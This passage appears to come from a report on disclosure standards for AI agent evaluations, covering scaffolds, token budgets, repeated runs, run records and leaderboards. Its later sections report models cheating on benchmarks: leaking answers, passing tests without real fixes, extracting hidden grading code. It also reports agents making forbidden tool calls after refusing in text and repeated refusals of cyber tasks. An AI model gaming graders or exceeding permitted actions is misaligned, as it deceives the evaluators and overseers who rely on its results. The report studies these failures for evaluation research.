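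NIST's guidance remains provisional. The international network of government AI institutes was still citing the initial public draft in July 2026. NIST said in January that it expected to write guidelines for other types of evaluation, and in November it asked for comments on a separate draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where SI means super intelligence. Separate guidance for benchmarks and uplift studies fits the claim-first view, because a study of how much a model helps people needs information about those people that a benchmark report doesn't.

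### What other governments advise

NIST's centre also helped found the international network, which brings together government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. In December 2025 it hosted members in San Diego to discuss automated tests. The following February, the network published a list of agreed practices and open questions, which NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes as a preliminary consensus.

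In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published a fuller document, *Best Practice*. It tells outside evaluators who run existing tests to settle their purpose before they start and refer to it in their reports. It also distinguishes scoring a model's answers from producing them. Scoring should always be the same for every model, or the comparison will partly measure differences between graders. How far to standardise the prompts and settings that produce the answers depends on the goal. If evaluators want to know what a model is capable of, they will learn little from a prompt that doesn't suit it.

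The network's advice on elicitation shows how a claim can require extra fields. Evaluators should tune prompts and settings on tasks that don't count toward the published score, because otherwise they may only find the settings that suit those tasks. As a rule of thumb, the network recommends experimenting on a handful of tasks, tuning on 70–80% of the total, and keeping 20–30% for the final score.

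Holding back tasks can make the score from a small test much less precise. The first Corvid team had 40 tasks. If it had held back 12 and the agent had solved 8 of them, the score would have been 67%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 39% to 86%. The interval for 26 successes in all 40 tasks is narrower, at about 50% to 78%, but it doesn't account for the risk that two months of tuning inflated the score. Readers of this team's report need to know how many tasks the team held back and which settings it tried and discarded. The team that ran two models in an unchanged scaffold could use all 40 tasks and would have no held-back tasks or discarded settings to report.

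Some of the network's other advice applies to every kind of claim. For example, evaluators should record which company served the model, because providers may run the same model with a shorter context or at lower numerical precision, which can change its abilities.

However, the document supports agent disclosure only indirectly. It does not cover tests of agents or safeguards, or the interpretation of results. The network says that its practices also apply to many agent tests, but it refers readers elsewhere, including to NIST's draft, for advice on scaffolds and on the isolated environments where agents run. The document also has no section on reporting, and much of its advice is about records that evaluators should keep, which they could do without publishing them.

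The Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI, also the acronym of the US centre's former name) has a post on ISED's website about what evaluators should share. The post applies to developers, governments and independent researchers as well as outside firms. The institute wants every report to cover at least the purpose of the test, any conflicts of interest, the method, the model and its settings, and the limits of the result. OpenAI's six items don't include conflicts of interest, a notable omission from advice to evaluators who may depend on a developer for access.

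According to the Canadian post, evaluators should state their purpose by saying whether they had in mind a typical user, a specialist or someone with bad intentions, and whether that person would ask once or rephrase the same request hundreds of times. Evaluators who use a language model as the grader should give its version and prompt, and say how much humans checked its work. Evaluators should also date questions whose answers can change, such as who is prime minister of Canada.

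The institute would also let disclosure vary with a system's risks and potential impact, and let evaluators withhold dangerous details. It expects report templates to become more common, and points to one from the US centre. Its advice is sensible but leaves a lot to the evaluator. For example, the post doesn't list the budget or the number of attempts among its minimum items, so an agent report could omit both unless the evaluator counted them as settings.

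### Who chooses the claim

If a report's required contents depend on its claim, a developer can choose a claim that is easy to report. Suppose Corvid 2's developer runs only the cheap comparison, labels it correctly and puts the 35% in the cyber-risk section of its system card. It describes the shared scaffold, the budget and the tasks, which is nearly everything a comparison requires. It doesn't have to explain why 5 million tokens would be enough for a skilled attacker, because it never claimed they would be. Many readers will still take the 35% as a measure of how dangerous the model is.

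In its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which 17 other groups also signed, the National Fair Housing Alliance describes applying NIST's draft to a test of whether language models steer home buyers by race. It found that the most important decisions came at the start, in defining what to measure and why. If evaluators don't think of discrimination at that point, they can miss it even if they run the test well and report it fully.

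A developer that reports only a comparison is not entitled to claim that its model is safe, and critics can point this out. But this safeguard relies on readers noticing which claim a score is labeled as supporting, and scores often circulate without that label.

Another possible safeguard is *preregistration*, which the network considers best practice. Under its version, evaluators write down and approve their experiments, and even draft the report, before they start work with the model. This makes it much harder to run a test of maximum ability, get an awkward result and present it as something else. But a developer can still choose a claim that is easy to support from the start, and a preregistration that only the developer can see gives others little evidence that the plan was followed.

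A better answer is to stop reporters from choosing which kind of claim their result is held to when a decision depends on it. If a developer offers a score as evidence that its model lacks a dangerous ability, the score should have to meet the requirements for a claim about maximum ability, whatever the developer calls it. STREAM already works a little like this, since it covers only tests of dangerous abilities and requires developers to explain how each test relates to a threat. NFHA wants something similar for discrimination, and asks NIST to make testing for it an explicit objective for systems in areas such as housing and lending. Such a rule would not cover launch posts that advertise a coding score, but less depends on them.

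Even if the claim were specified, someone would still have to judge whether the testers had met it. This is harder than spotting an empty field, because whether a scaffold was the "strongest credible" one is a matter of opinion, and the developer usually knows far more about it than critics do. Reporting results at more than one token budget would help. If the first Corvid team had reported 25 successes at 25 million tokens and 26 at 50 million, readers could reasonably conclude that more tokens would add little. If the first figure had been 18, they would know that the ceiling was probably higher than 65%. OpenAI's rule on lower bounds already implies this kind of check. There is no equally simple check for the scaffold, because a score that has stopped rising with more tokens in one scaffold may rise again in a better one.

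## Publishing run records, or testing every agent on common infrastructure

In October 2025, the UK AI Security Institute described a test of nine models on hacking tasks. It had set every reasoning model to "high" reasoning effort, but the run records showed that the reasoning models from one of the two developers had barely reasoned. A report field listing the effort setting would have been accurate but misleading.

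Testers fill in written fields with what they set up or believe happened, and honest testers can be wrong. This is the main weakness of written fields, whether they come from a fixed list or depend on the claim. With the run record, other people can check what the agent did and score the run again under a different rule.

A common test bed reduces the differences in how agents are tested. Every agent gets its tasks from the same software, and the same code grades and logs the results, so testers have fewer differences to report and readers have fewer to allow for.

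### What a rollout card contains

The most detailed proposal for publishing records came out in May 2026. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, argue that reproducible agent research depends on run records rather than scores. Their "rollout card" is a bundle of files that contains:

- the run records, including the task, the state of the environment, every message and tool call, the files the agent produced, timings and failures
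- a register of the rules that turned these records into scores, with code or version numbers where available
- for each score, a "drops manifest", which lists what the scoring ignored or filtered out
- any restrictions on access, and whether the published records are complete, redacted or only a summary

For example, a scoring rule may use only whether the agent succeeded, not how long each action took. The manifest lists this omission, so a researcher who wants to study speed knows to consult the full record.

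Masters and colleagues built software that produces the cards and released 21 bundles made from public data, four of which contain no step-by-step records. They also used existing releases to answer new questions without running any agents. In records from MAESTRO, a collection of runs by teams of agents, the median failed run used about 78,500 tokens and the median successful run about 11,600, a difference that a table of success rates would not show. Hard tasks probably take longer and fail more often, so the difference doesn't show that extra work causes failure.

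Another of their examples is less convincing as a discovery. In the GAP safety benchmark, 1,002 of the 4,855 responses whose text was judged safe also included a forbidden tool call. In nearly all of these, the agent refused the request in writing and made the call anyway. The result is important, but GAP's researchers had clearly thought of the question, since they titled their paper with the claim that text safety does not transfer to tool calls.

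### One record, several scores

In April 2026, Masters and colleagues examined 50 repositories that calculate benchmark scores or training metrics for agents, to see what the code does when a run crashes, times out or produces output the grader can't read. They graded each repository from 0, if it shows all failures next to the score, to 3, if the failures change the headline number.

No repository got a 0. Nine entries log failures somewhere but don't show them beside the score, 31 drop them without a visible count, and in 11 the failures change the headline score. The entries add up to 51 because one repository, simple-evals, handles failures differently in different tests. In its SimpleQA test, the code marks a question as "not attempted" if it can't read the grading model's verdict, and leaves it out of the accuracy figure. If an agent got 60 questions right and 20 wrong, and the verdicts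 on another 20 were unreadable, its accuracy would be 75% rather than 60%.

The audit shows what common software leaves out by default, but not how many published scores are misleading. Masters and colleagues chose the repositories by category rather than at random, and a careful researcher could still count the failures by hand.

They also list 37 cases where two pieces of software give different values for what should be the same measurement, but this evidence is more mixed. In one case, the model LLaMA-65B scored 63.7 on a multiple-choice test under one team's code and 48.8 under another's, because the two teams used different prompts and their code picked out the answers differently. Rescoring the old records would close only part of that gap, because the model's answers also depend on the prompts.

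Their rescoring experiment is cleaner, because it keeps the agents' outputs fixed and changes only the rule.

| Benchmark | What changed in the scoring | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval and GPQA (short programming and science questions) | How the code runs the test or extracts the answer | 0.6 and 1.0 points |
| BrowseComp (web research) | Fixed rules or a language model as the grader | 4.2 points |
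| SWE-bench Verified | Whether a missing patch counts as a failure or drops out | The gap between two agents is 15.6 or 13.3 points |
| τ-bench | Whether the grader checks the final database or the tool calls | 16.9 points; GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet change places |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | Whether a pass means beating the median or winning a gold medal | 34.2% or 13.3% |

The SWE-bench row compares two agents built on the same version of GPT-4o. One submitted no patch for 50 of the 500 tasks, the other for four, so a rule that ignores missing patches helps the first agent much more.

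The MLE-Bench gap is the largest but probably the least worrying, because beating the median and winning gold are different achievements and a single field for the pass mark would prevent confusion. The τ-bench result is a better argument for publishing records, since both graders are meant to show whether the agent did its job. Readers could learn from a field which grader the testers used, but they would need the records to find out that the other grader reverses the ranking.

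### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest attempt to test agents on common infrastructure, called HAL. To enter an agent, a researcher wraps it in a small Python function that takes a task and returns an answer. HAL's open-source software then starts the virtual machines, assigns the tasks, logs every model call, calculates the cost from the tokens and current prices, and grades the answers. It can use hundreds of machines at once, which cuts evaluation time from weeks to hours.

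The paper reports 21,730 runs of nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on nine benchmarks, which cover web navigation, programming, scientific research and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000, or a little under $2 each. Kapoor and colleagues found that earlier work had tested four or more of the nine models in the same scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks.

The logs contain 2.5 billion tokens, far too many for people to read. Kapoor and colleagues used Docent, a tool in which language models search the logs for behaviour that matches a written description, and checked a sample of its findings by hand. Across 1,634 records from three benchmarks, they found eight cases where an agent came across the official answer on Hugging Face or arXiv, which host datasets and papers. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent ran into an obstacle such as a crashed browser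 or a missing file. The obstacle may not have caused every one of these failures, but all of them lower the agent's score.

The logs also showed that mistakes in some tasks could do serious harm, such as when one agent booked flights with the wrong credit card. A benchmark would give that agent the same zero as one that gave up, although a customer would much prefer the one that gave up.

The most useful discovery was a fault in HAL's own tests. A scaffold from τ-bench's official repository gave the agent worked examples, some of which were real test questions. Kapoor and colleagues noticed this only after paying for the runs, and then discarded the results. In a report with a scaffold field, the entry would have been "official few-shot scaffold", which few readers would have questioned.

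A common test bed can't control everything. Kapoor and colleagues, for example, had to deal with providers that changed a model without notice. Somebody also has to maintain the test bed. Kapoor and colleagues promised two years of maintenance, including tests of new models, but according to Princeton University's *HAL* site, the team has paused adding models and is now working on reliability, such as whether an agent behaves consistently and safely across repeated runs. The site now reports 26,597 runs, but no model in its lists of top performers is newer than Claude Opus 4.5. Anyone who wants to compare newer models has to run the software themselves.

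### What testers find when they read the logs

Testers can learn a lot from run records even if they never publish them. In December 2025, Hamin and Edelman, of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, described a search of the centre's old logs for cheating, their term for roughly what others call reward hacking. Some models had found the answer somewhere they shouldn't have, and others had satisfied the automatic grader without doing the task.

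CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains the method, in which three language models read each log, along with a list of known tricks and details of the intended solution. Each model rated its confidence in any cheating it found on a scale of 1 to 10, and the centre counted cases whose ratings averaged at least 5. People then checked every case in which cheating had apparently worked.

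| Benchmark | Tasks | Successful cheating | Share of logs, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 40 | GPT‑5 found answers online three times, o3 once | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 498 | o3 looked up newer versions of the code twice | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 498 | o4-mini passed the tests on five tasks without a real fix | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, the centre's own version | 15 | Several models got the required effect without the intended security flaw | 4.8% |

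On CVE-Bench, for example, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a specific flaw to make a server hang. Instead, it sent endless random data until the server stopped responding, and the grader accepted this.

The cheating found on SWE-bench is too rare to change many rankings, since even o4-mini's five cases are only 1% of its tasks. CVE-Bench is more worrying, because several models found the same loopholes in a few tasks. But CAISI warns against drawing conclusions about particular models from the counts. The logs came from old tests with different models and numbers of attempts, and the search may have missed some cases. Cheating can also distort other evaluations more, as METR's much larger correction to GPT‑5.4's time horizon shows.

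Models tried to cheat much more often than they succeeded. In one comparison, all 14 models tried to guess the secret string that solves a Cybench puzzle, and none guessed correctly.

Hamin and Edelman advise evaluators to review their logs with the help of AI tools, close loopholes, state the rules clearly in the prompt, and agree on what agents may use for each benchmark. Agreeing on this would also make written fields more useful. The centre gave agents internet access on SWE-bench so that they could install software. A field for internet access would have warned readers of the risk, and the logs showed how often agents took advantage of that access.

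UK AISI's study shows how logs can also reveal that a score is too low. The institute gave nine models ten attempts at each of 71 tasks, which produced 6,390 records. About 30% of one model's records were unusually long, around 800 messages each. Almost everything the model wrote in them was some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", usually typed into the tool for submitting answers. The model used that tool 60,000 times across its 710 attempts. A reader who saw only the score would have attributed the failures to a lack of skill.

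Three other models used a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, although the scaffold was designed for a tool call in nearly every message. UK AISI thinks different prompts might have helped, but it can't tell from the records by how much and would have to rerun the tests to find out. Its more detailed scans also covered only some of the records.

Automatic review can also make mistakes, so it needs checking. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes a later paper, written with UK AISI and other evaluators, on how to design and validate automatic review tools.

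### Runs that nobody discloses

Complete records of one run don't reveal other runs that the tester didn't publish. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks every time it tries. Its developer runs the whole benchmark ten times and publishes only the best run, with complete records. On average, the published score will be about 58%, and rescoring the records will confirm it because they are genuine.

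Masters and colleagues acknowledge that rollout cards don't prevent selective reporting. Common infrastructure helps if an independent operator does all the runs and publishes them. But a developer can run HAL's software privately as often as it likes, so preventing selective reporting depends largely on a leaderboard's rules for accepting results.

The usual remedy in medicine and psychology is pre-registration. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, adapts pre-registration into a protocol for AI tests. Evaluators set their goals, design the test and write a plan, which they send to a repository that timestamps it. They then collect and analyse the data and submit a final report that explains every departure from the plan. If the developer in the example had registered a plan for a single run, it would have to explain the other nine runs in its final report.

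Carro and colleagues complain that the largest developers say very little in their system cards about why they include some benchmarks, or whether they ran others and left them out. Even full details of the published tests would not provide this information.

People often object that pre-registration takes too much work at the start. Carro and colleagues reply that evaluators would have to do most of that work later anyway, and that it's better to discover a gap in the plan before paying for the runs. This seems right. They also argue that a fixed plan doesn't prevent exploration, because evaluators can change anything as long as they disclose the change. That works less well for agents, because finding a good scaffold largely means trying things that weren't in the plan. Evaluators could still specify in the plan how long the search will last and which tasks they will hold back for the final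 score.

More seriously, pre-registration reveals hidden runs only if evaluators register honestly and somebody checks. The protocol allows private registration. A developer could also run the test first and register it afterwards, or register ten plans and report on one. Carro and colleagues argue that public registration discourages late registration, since reviewers may ask for changes that can't be made once the test is finished. A public register would also let outsiders spot plans that never led to a report. But a developer that registers nothing leaves no record, so a voluntary system will work best on developers who would have reported their runs honestly anyway.

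PREP-Eval may also be hard to use in testing before a model's release, where it would matter most. Carro and colleagues say that it doesn't suit very short timelines or routine tests with established methods, and much pre-release testing probably fits that description. They demonstrate it on six cases, but five apply the protocol to existing studies and the sixth is hypothetical, so there is no evidence yet of how well evaluators would follow it.

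### Cost, secrecy and the common scaffold

HAL's runs cost under $2 each on average, but some combinations of model and benchmark are very expensive to test. Kapoor and colleagues never tested Claude Opus 4.1 on the web benchmark Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000, half of what they spent on everything else. Publishing records costs much less, since the tester has already paid for the runs, and it can save others the cost of repeating them. Most of the extra cost comes from reading the records and removing sensitive material.

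Run records can include personal data or working instructions for an attack. A rollout card lets the publisher withhold this material and say what is missing and why. This is honest, but a card reduced to a summary is another set of written fields, which nobody can use to rescore the test. Where the details have to stay secret, it would be better to let an independent reviewer rescore the test from the full records and publish the result. UK AISI's study is a partial example of this approach, since it reported refusals while keeping its tasks private and the models unnamed.

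Published records can also reveal a benchmark's answers. HAL encrypts its records so that programs collecting training data can't read them automatically. But the site offers the decryption script to everyone, so an agent with internet access could presumably download and run it. Agents have already found answers on public websites. Encryption seems a reasonable compromise for benchmarks that are already public, but not for private tasks, which lose much of their value once anyone can read them.

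Some records will be incomplete because the developer keeps the model's reasoning hidden. The missing reasoning doesn't matter much for rescoring, which mostly depends on what the agent did. The forbidden tool calls in GAP, for example, are visible without it. It matters more for tests of whether a model is deliberately doing badly. Apollo needed GPT‑5.5's reasoning to see how often the model suspected it was being tested.

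A common scaffold may make agents look worse than they are. HAL has a general-purpose scaffold that works on several benchmarks, but agents usually score higher with scaffolds built for a single benchmark. They did so in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench and 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. There is also no obviously neutral choice of scaffold. On Online Mind2Web, Claude models did better with Browser-Use and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, so using either one for every agent would favour one of the developers.

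HAL avoids part of this problem by standardising the tasks, grading and logs while accepting any scaffold that fits its interface. When the team moved Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Code on CORE-Bench, the score rose so much that they declared the benchmark solved. But when developers enter their own best scaffolds, readers again need to know what each scaffold was and how much work went into it. The logs show the prompts and tools the agent used but not the tuning behind them, so developers still have to report that.

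## Which conditions change a capability score most

Six conditions recur in agent tests: the scaffold, the sampling budget, the attempts, the excluded tasks, the attack set and the safeguard settings. None of the five most concrete proposals covers all six. In the table, "Full credit only" means that a report that omits the item can still earn half a point under STREAM.

| Field | STREAM | OpenAI's playbook | Zhu and Cai | Moghadasi and Ghaderi | Rollout cards |
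|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Required | Required | Required | Required | Only what the records show |
| Budget | Full credit only | Required | Required | Cost | What the agent used, not its limit |
| Attempts | Mean or best run required; number of runs for full credit only | Number, but not the combining rule | Number, but not the combining rule | No separate field | Published runs and the scoring rule |
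| Excluded tasks | Full credit only | No | Number attempted, but not what was left out | No separate field | Whatever the scoring dropped |
| Attack set | No | In safeguard tests | No | No | No separate field |
| Safeguard settings | Required | Required | No | No | No separate field |

The proposals cover attack sets least. Only OpenAI asks for the attack strategy, and only when the claim is about safeguards. Coverage of excluded tasks is slightly better. Masters and colleagues want a list of everything excluded from scoring, although a task that the tester never ran may leave no record. Coverage of safeguard settings is similarly limited, since two proposals require disclosing them outright and the other three don't mention them.

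The proposals don't rank these fields by their effect on a score. By this reference's own simple test, a field matters if changing the condition changes the score, reports differ on the condition, and readers can't work it out from the rest of the report. Changing the benchmark, for example, would change a score greatly, but every report names its benchmark, so a standard gains little by requiring it. A field can also matter when reports don't differ on it. If every tester used the same low token limit, their scores would be comparable but might all understate what the agents can do.

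Attack sets and safeguard settings mainly affect tests of security and misuse. The other four fields affect almost every capability score, and measurements now exist for each field.

### Scaffold

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) varied the scaffold and kept most other conditions the same. Before running anything, they picked 50 of the 200 public tasks in Terminal-Bench Pro, a set of command-line problems. They ran each task once with each of two models in each of three open-source scaffolds, for 300 runs of up to 15 minutes each. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

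| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus | MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task (Qwen, MiniMax) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% (34–62) | 38% (24–52) | 28,000 and 37,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% (36–64) | 46% (32–60) | 841,000 and 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% (36–64) | 46% (32–60) | 1.1 million and 1.5 million |

The largest difference between scaffolds is 8 points, with an interval from 0 to 18, and 50 tasks are too few to rule out a large effect. The paper's figures are also slightly inconsistent. Its breakdown of failures shows that, with MiniMax, Goose solved 17 tasks and OpenCode solved 22, which would be a gap of 10 points.

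An average can also hide larger differences on some kinds of task. On the eight tasks that ask for a new program, OpenHands-SDK succeeded in 11 of 16 runs (69%) and the other two scaffolds in 6 of 16 each (38%). With so few runs, the gap may be partly luck. Vats and Golev also gave all three scaffolds nearly the same system prompt and the same advice on debugging and testing, so scaffolds probably differ more as their makers ship them.

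The roughly fortyfold difference in tokens would matter a great deal to anyone paying for the agent, but Goose's figure looks too low. With Qwen, it comes to between 700 and 800 tokens per turn, although a model normally has to re-read the whole conversation at each turn. Vats and Golev list differences in how the scaffolds count tokens among the likely causes of the gap, so some of it may not reflect a difference in actual use.

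Changing the scaffold can have a much larger effect on the score itself. On CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, switching to the Claude Code scaffold led the HAL team to declare the benchmark solved. OpenAI cites this as a case where the scaffold changed both the score and the cost, but gives no figures.

Even agents built on the same named scaffold can score differently. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, tested two versions of an agent built on OpenAI's Codex that differed in one instruction. The new instruction encouraged the agent to stop and report when it ran into difficulty, after which a script reminded it of the goal and let it continue. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games whose rules the agent has to discover, the new instruction raised the mean score by 1.4 to 7.3 percentage points across four combinations of model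 and reasoning effort. On Terminal-Bench, the changes were small and went in both directions.

The improved agent still did worse than one with a scaffold written for ARC-AGI-3. Rodionov then had a script decide when to restart a failed game, instead of the agent. This closed between 34% and 60% of the remaining gap, although the agent already had the information needed for that decision. The description "a Codex-based agent" would fit all these versions, so the scaffold field needs at least a version number and the prompts.

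Scaffolds therefore pass all three parts of the test, but their effect is hard to predict. Vats and Golev found differences in pass rate that could be due to chance, while the difference on CORE-Bench was very large.

### Sampling budget

According to OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that performance on its cyber ranges improved by up to 59% when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and that it was still rising at the highest budget.

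The 59% is most likely a relative increase in the average number of attack steps completed. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that the score on the institute's main range, "The Last Ones", is the average number of steps an agent completes in a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. On that reading, an agent that averaged 10 steps with 10 million tokens would average about 16 with 100 million, but might never complete the whole attack with either budget. "Up to" means that 59% was the largest gain, so other gains may have been smaller.

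AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a wider set of tests, in which the institute raised the budget gradually and recorded how performance changed.

| Test | Change in budget | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's narrow cyber tasks, best models | 2.5 million to 50 million tokens | Time horizon rises from about 2 hours to 14 |
| The same tasks, one recent model | 2.5 million to 50 million | Time horizon rises from about 40 minutes to 4 hours |
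| Two software engineering benchmarks | 1 million to 10 million | About 25% better |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | Up to 5 million | About 22% better |
| HealthBench (healthcare) | Usual budgets and above | No further gain |

The time horizons here are for an 80% success rate. AISI doesn't say whether the 25% and 22% are relative gains or percentage points.

AISI's earlier post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, says that the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation unless AISI has since added longer tasks. In the same post, AISI said that without the limit of 2.5 million tokens, success rates were too high to calculate a time horizon. The direction of the effect seems secure, though its exact size is uncertain.

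AISI explains that budgets matter so much because agents need more tokens for tasks that take skilled humans longer. In its own cyber tasks and METR's software tasks, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. On the narrow cyber suite, AISI found that agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

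The token limit can also distort comparisons over time, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. For models released over the past year, AISI estimates that the trend in time horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A 60% steeper trend would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three. Two institutes could therefore disagree about the pace of progress just because they chose different limits.

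AISI keeps the low budget limit for its main trend so that it can compare new models with old ones. This is reasonable for a comparison, but AISI says the resulting scores understate what the models can do. To estimate ability, it recommends reporting a curve of scores at different budgets.

More computation doesn't always raise a score. Kapoor and colleagues compared higher and lower reasoning effort, which affects how much a model thinks before it acts, in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. In 21 of them, the higher effort gave an equal or lower score. A model's budget includes both its reasoning effort and how long it can work, so a report should state both.

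Testers can tell whether a limit was too low from their records of how each run ended, but readers rarely can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes checking after each evaluation whether the model had enough tokens. The budget field could usefully include the share of failed runs that ended at the limit. If that share is only 2%, a higher limit would probably change the score little in that scaffold, whereas at 60% the score mostly reflects the limit.

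### Attempts and repeated runs

An agent can solve a task once and fail it the next time under identical conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on every task in two benchmarks, GAIA (165 questions that require web browsing and work with files) and the airline part of τ-bench.

The evaluations used a temperature of zero where possible to minimize randomness. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. Even at zero, rounding differences in the hardware can change an answer, for example when a server is handling more requests at once. Reasoning models don't let users choose the temperature, so those ran at the providers' default settings.

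The consistency score is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the share of successful runs on each task. A task gets 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, so an agent that fails every run of every task has a perfect consistency score. A task gets 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two.

Consistency was low for all 15 models, and the newest ones did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, and so vary more from one run to the next. The study used one scaffold per benchmark, and another might have given different results.

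Low consistency on single tasks doesn't necessarily make the overall score unreliable, because lucky and unlucky results on different tasks partly cancel out. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance on every GAIA question, which is the worst case for this kind of noise. The standard deviation of its score across runs would be about 4 percentage points, compared with about 2 on a benchmark with 500 tasks and about 10 on one with 26. The number of runs therefore matters most for small benchmarks.

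Cyber ranges are an extreme case, because a tester may have only one or two of them. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of ranges for testing attacks by AI systems, also reports high variation between runs. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview completed the range "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. A tester who made only one attempt would probably have reported a failure. Even with ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 11% to 60%.

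AISI reports that a later version of the same model completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts. The increase from 3 to 6 could easily be chance, although the later version also completed a second range that no model had completed before. This possible difference between versions is also a reason to report the exact version, which the six fields above leave out.

The rule for combining attempts can change a score far more than noise does. In METR's results for GPT-5 on tasks that take human experts between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR uses neither of the following rules, but the same runs would score about 67% if any success counted as solving a task and about 33% if every run had to succeed.

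In March 2026, Princeton researchers commented on NIST's draft practices, based on an earlier version of their reliability study with 14 models. According to Princeton University, the draft treats the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers want standards to make repeated runs a basic requirement instead, and they want reports to show how much the results vary on each task.

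Two agents can both score 70% even if one fails the same 30% of tasks in every run and the other fails different tasks each time. A company can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but it can't do this with the second. The difference matters more if the agent works without supervision.

Running an evaluation five times costs five times as much as running it once, and would add little precision to an average over 500 tasks. It seems better to require every report to state the number of runs and how their results were combined, and to require repeated runs only when the benchmark is small or the claim is about how consistently the agent succeeds.

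### Excluded tasks

Excluding a small share of the tasks can't change a score much. In 2025, for example, OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 4.6%. Given a model's score on the remaining 477, its score on all 500 must lie within a range 4.6 percentage points wide.

Rabanser and colleagues left 24 of the 50 airline tasks out of their τ-bench evaluation because earlier research had found errors in them, such as wrong answers in the answer key. Accuracy rose significantly for the agents they compared. Leaving out these tasks clearly improved the benchmark, but a score on the remaining 26 isn't comparable with older scores on all 50. Knowing how many tasks were excluded doesn't help much, because an agent's score on all 50 could still fall anywhere in a 48-point range.

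Faulty tasks can affect other measurements too. An agent that is confident in a correct answer will look overconfident if the answer key is wrong. The Princeton University comment warned NIST that such faults can distort measures of reliability more than measures of accuracy. This seems to depend on the measure of reliability. When Rabanser and colleagues later removed the faulty tasks, the agents' confidence matched their results better, but their consistency didn't reliably improve.

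Exclusions do worst on the last part of the test. The number of missing tasks lets a reader at least calculate the range of possible scores, and a list of those tasks allows a fairer comparison with another agent on the tasks that both attempted. Both take little effort to report, so their small average effect is no reason to omit them.

### Cheating

An agent's score can depend heavily on how testers handle results it got by cheating. According to OpenAI, METR's correction for reward hacking lowered GPT‑5.4's time horizon from about 13 hours to about 6.

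METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT‑5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same basic scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it. METR calculated the model's time horizon under three rules.

| What METR did with the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
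|---|---|---|
| Counted them as failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The results differ so much partly because of how METR calculates a time horizon. It fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, then finds the task length at which this chance is 50%. For a strong model, that length depends heavily on the longest tasks, and METR had no data left for several of those tasks after it discarded the cheating attempts.

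METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and it regards anything above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. The 24-fold difference between scoring rules therefore shows that this test could no longer measure the model's ability well, not that the model became more capable. Readers would not have learned this from the 11.3-hour figure alone.

Any rule for scoring attempts in which the model cheated can bias the capability score. Counting them as failures may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut hadn't been there. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding them can bias the score upwards if models cheat mainly on tasks they can't solve.

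Cheating could share a field with the other scoring rules, or with OpenAI's validity checks, which also cover refusals and leaked answers. In many tests cheating hardly affects the score, so a separate field would often contain nothing of interest. In the US centre's review of SWE-bench Verified, for example, even the worst case involved only 1% of the tasks.

I'd expect a shared field to hide exactly the cases that matter, however. 

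The treatment of cheating passes all three parts of the test when a model cheats often. It can change the score a lot, testers handle it differently, and readers can't detect it without the run records. It deserves its own field, which should state how the testers looked for cheating, how many runs they flagged, how they scored those runs, and what the result would be if the flagged successes counted as failures or as successes. Testers should be allowed to answer "We didn't look" but not to leave the field blank, because readers could take a blank to mean that there was no cheating.

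The field should also include the rules the agent was given. METR's definition of cheating covers strategies that the task forbids, so the same behaviour might be allowed under different instructions.

### How the fields rank

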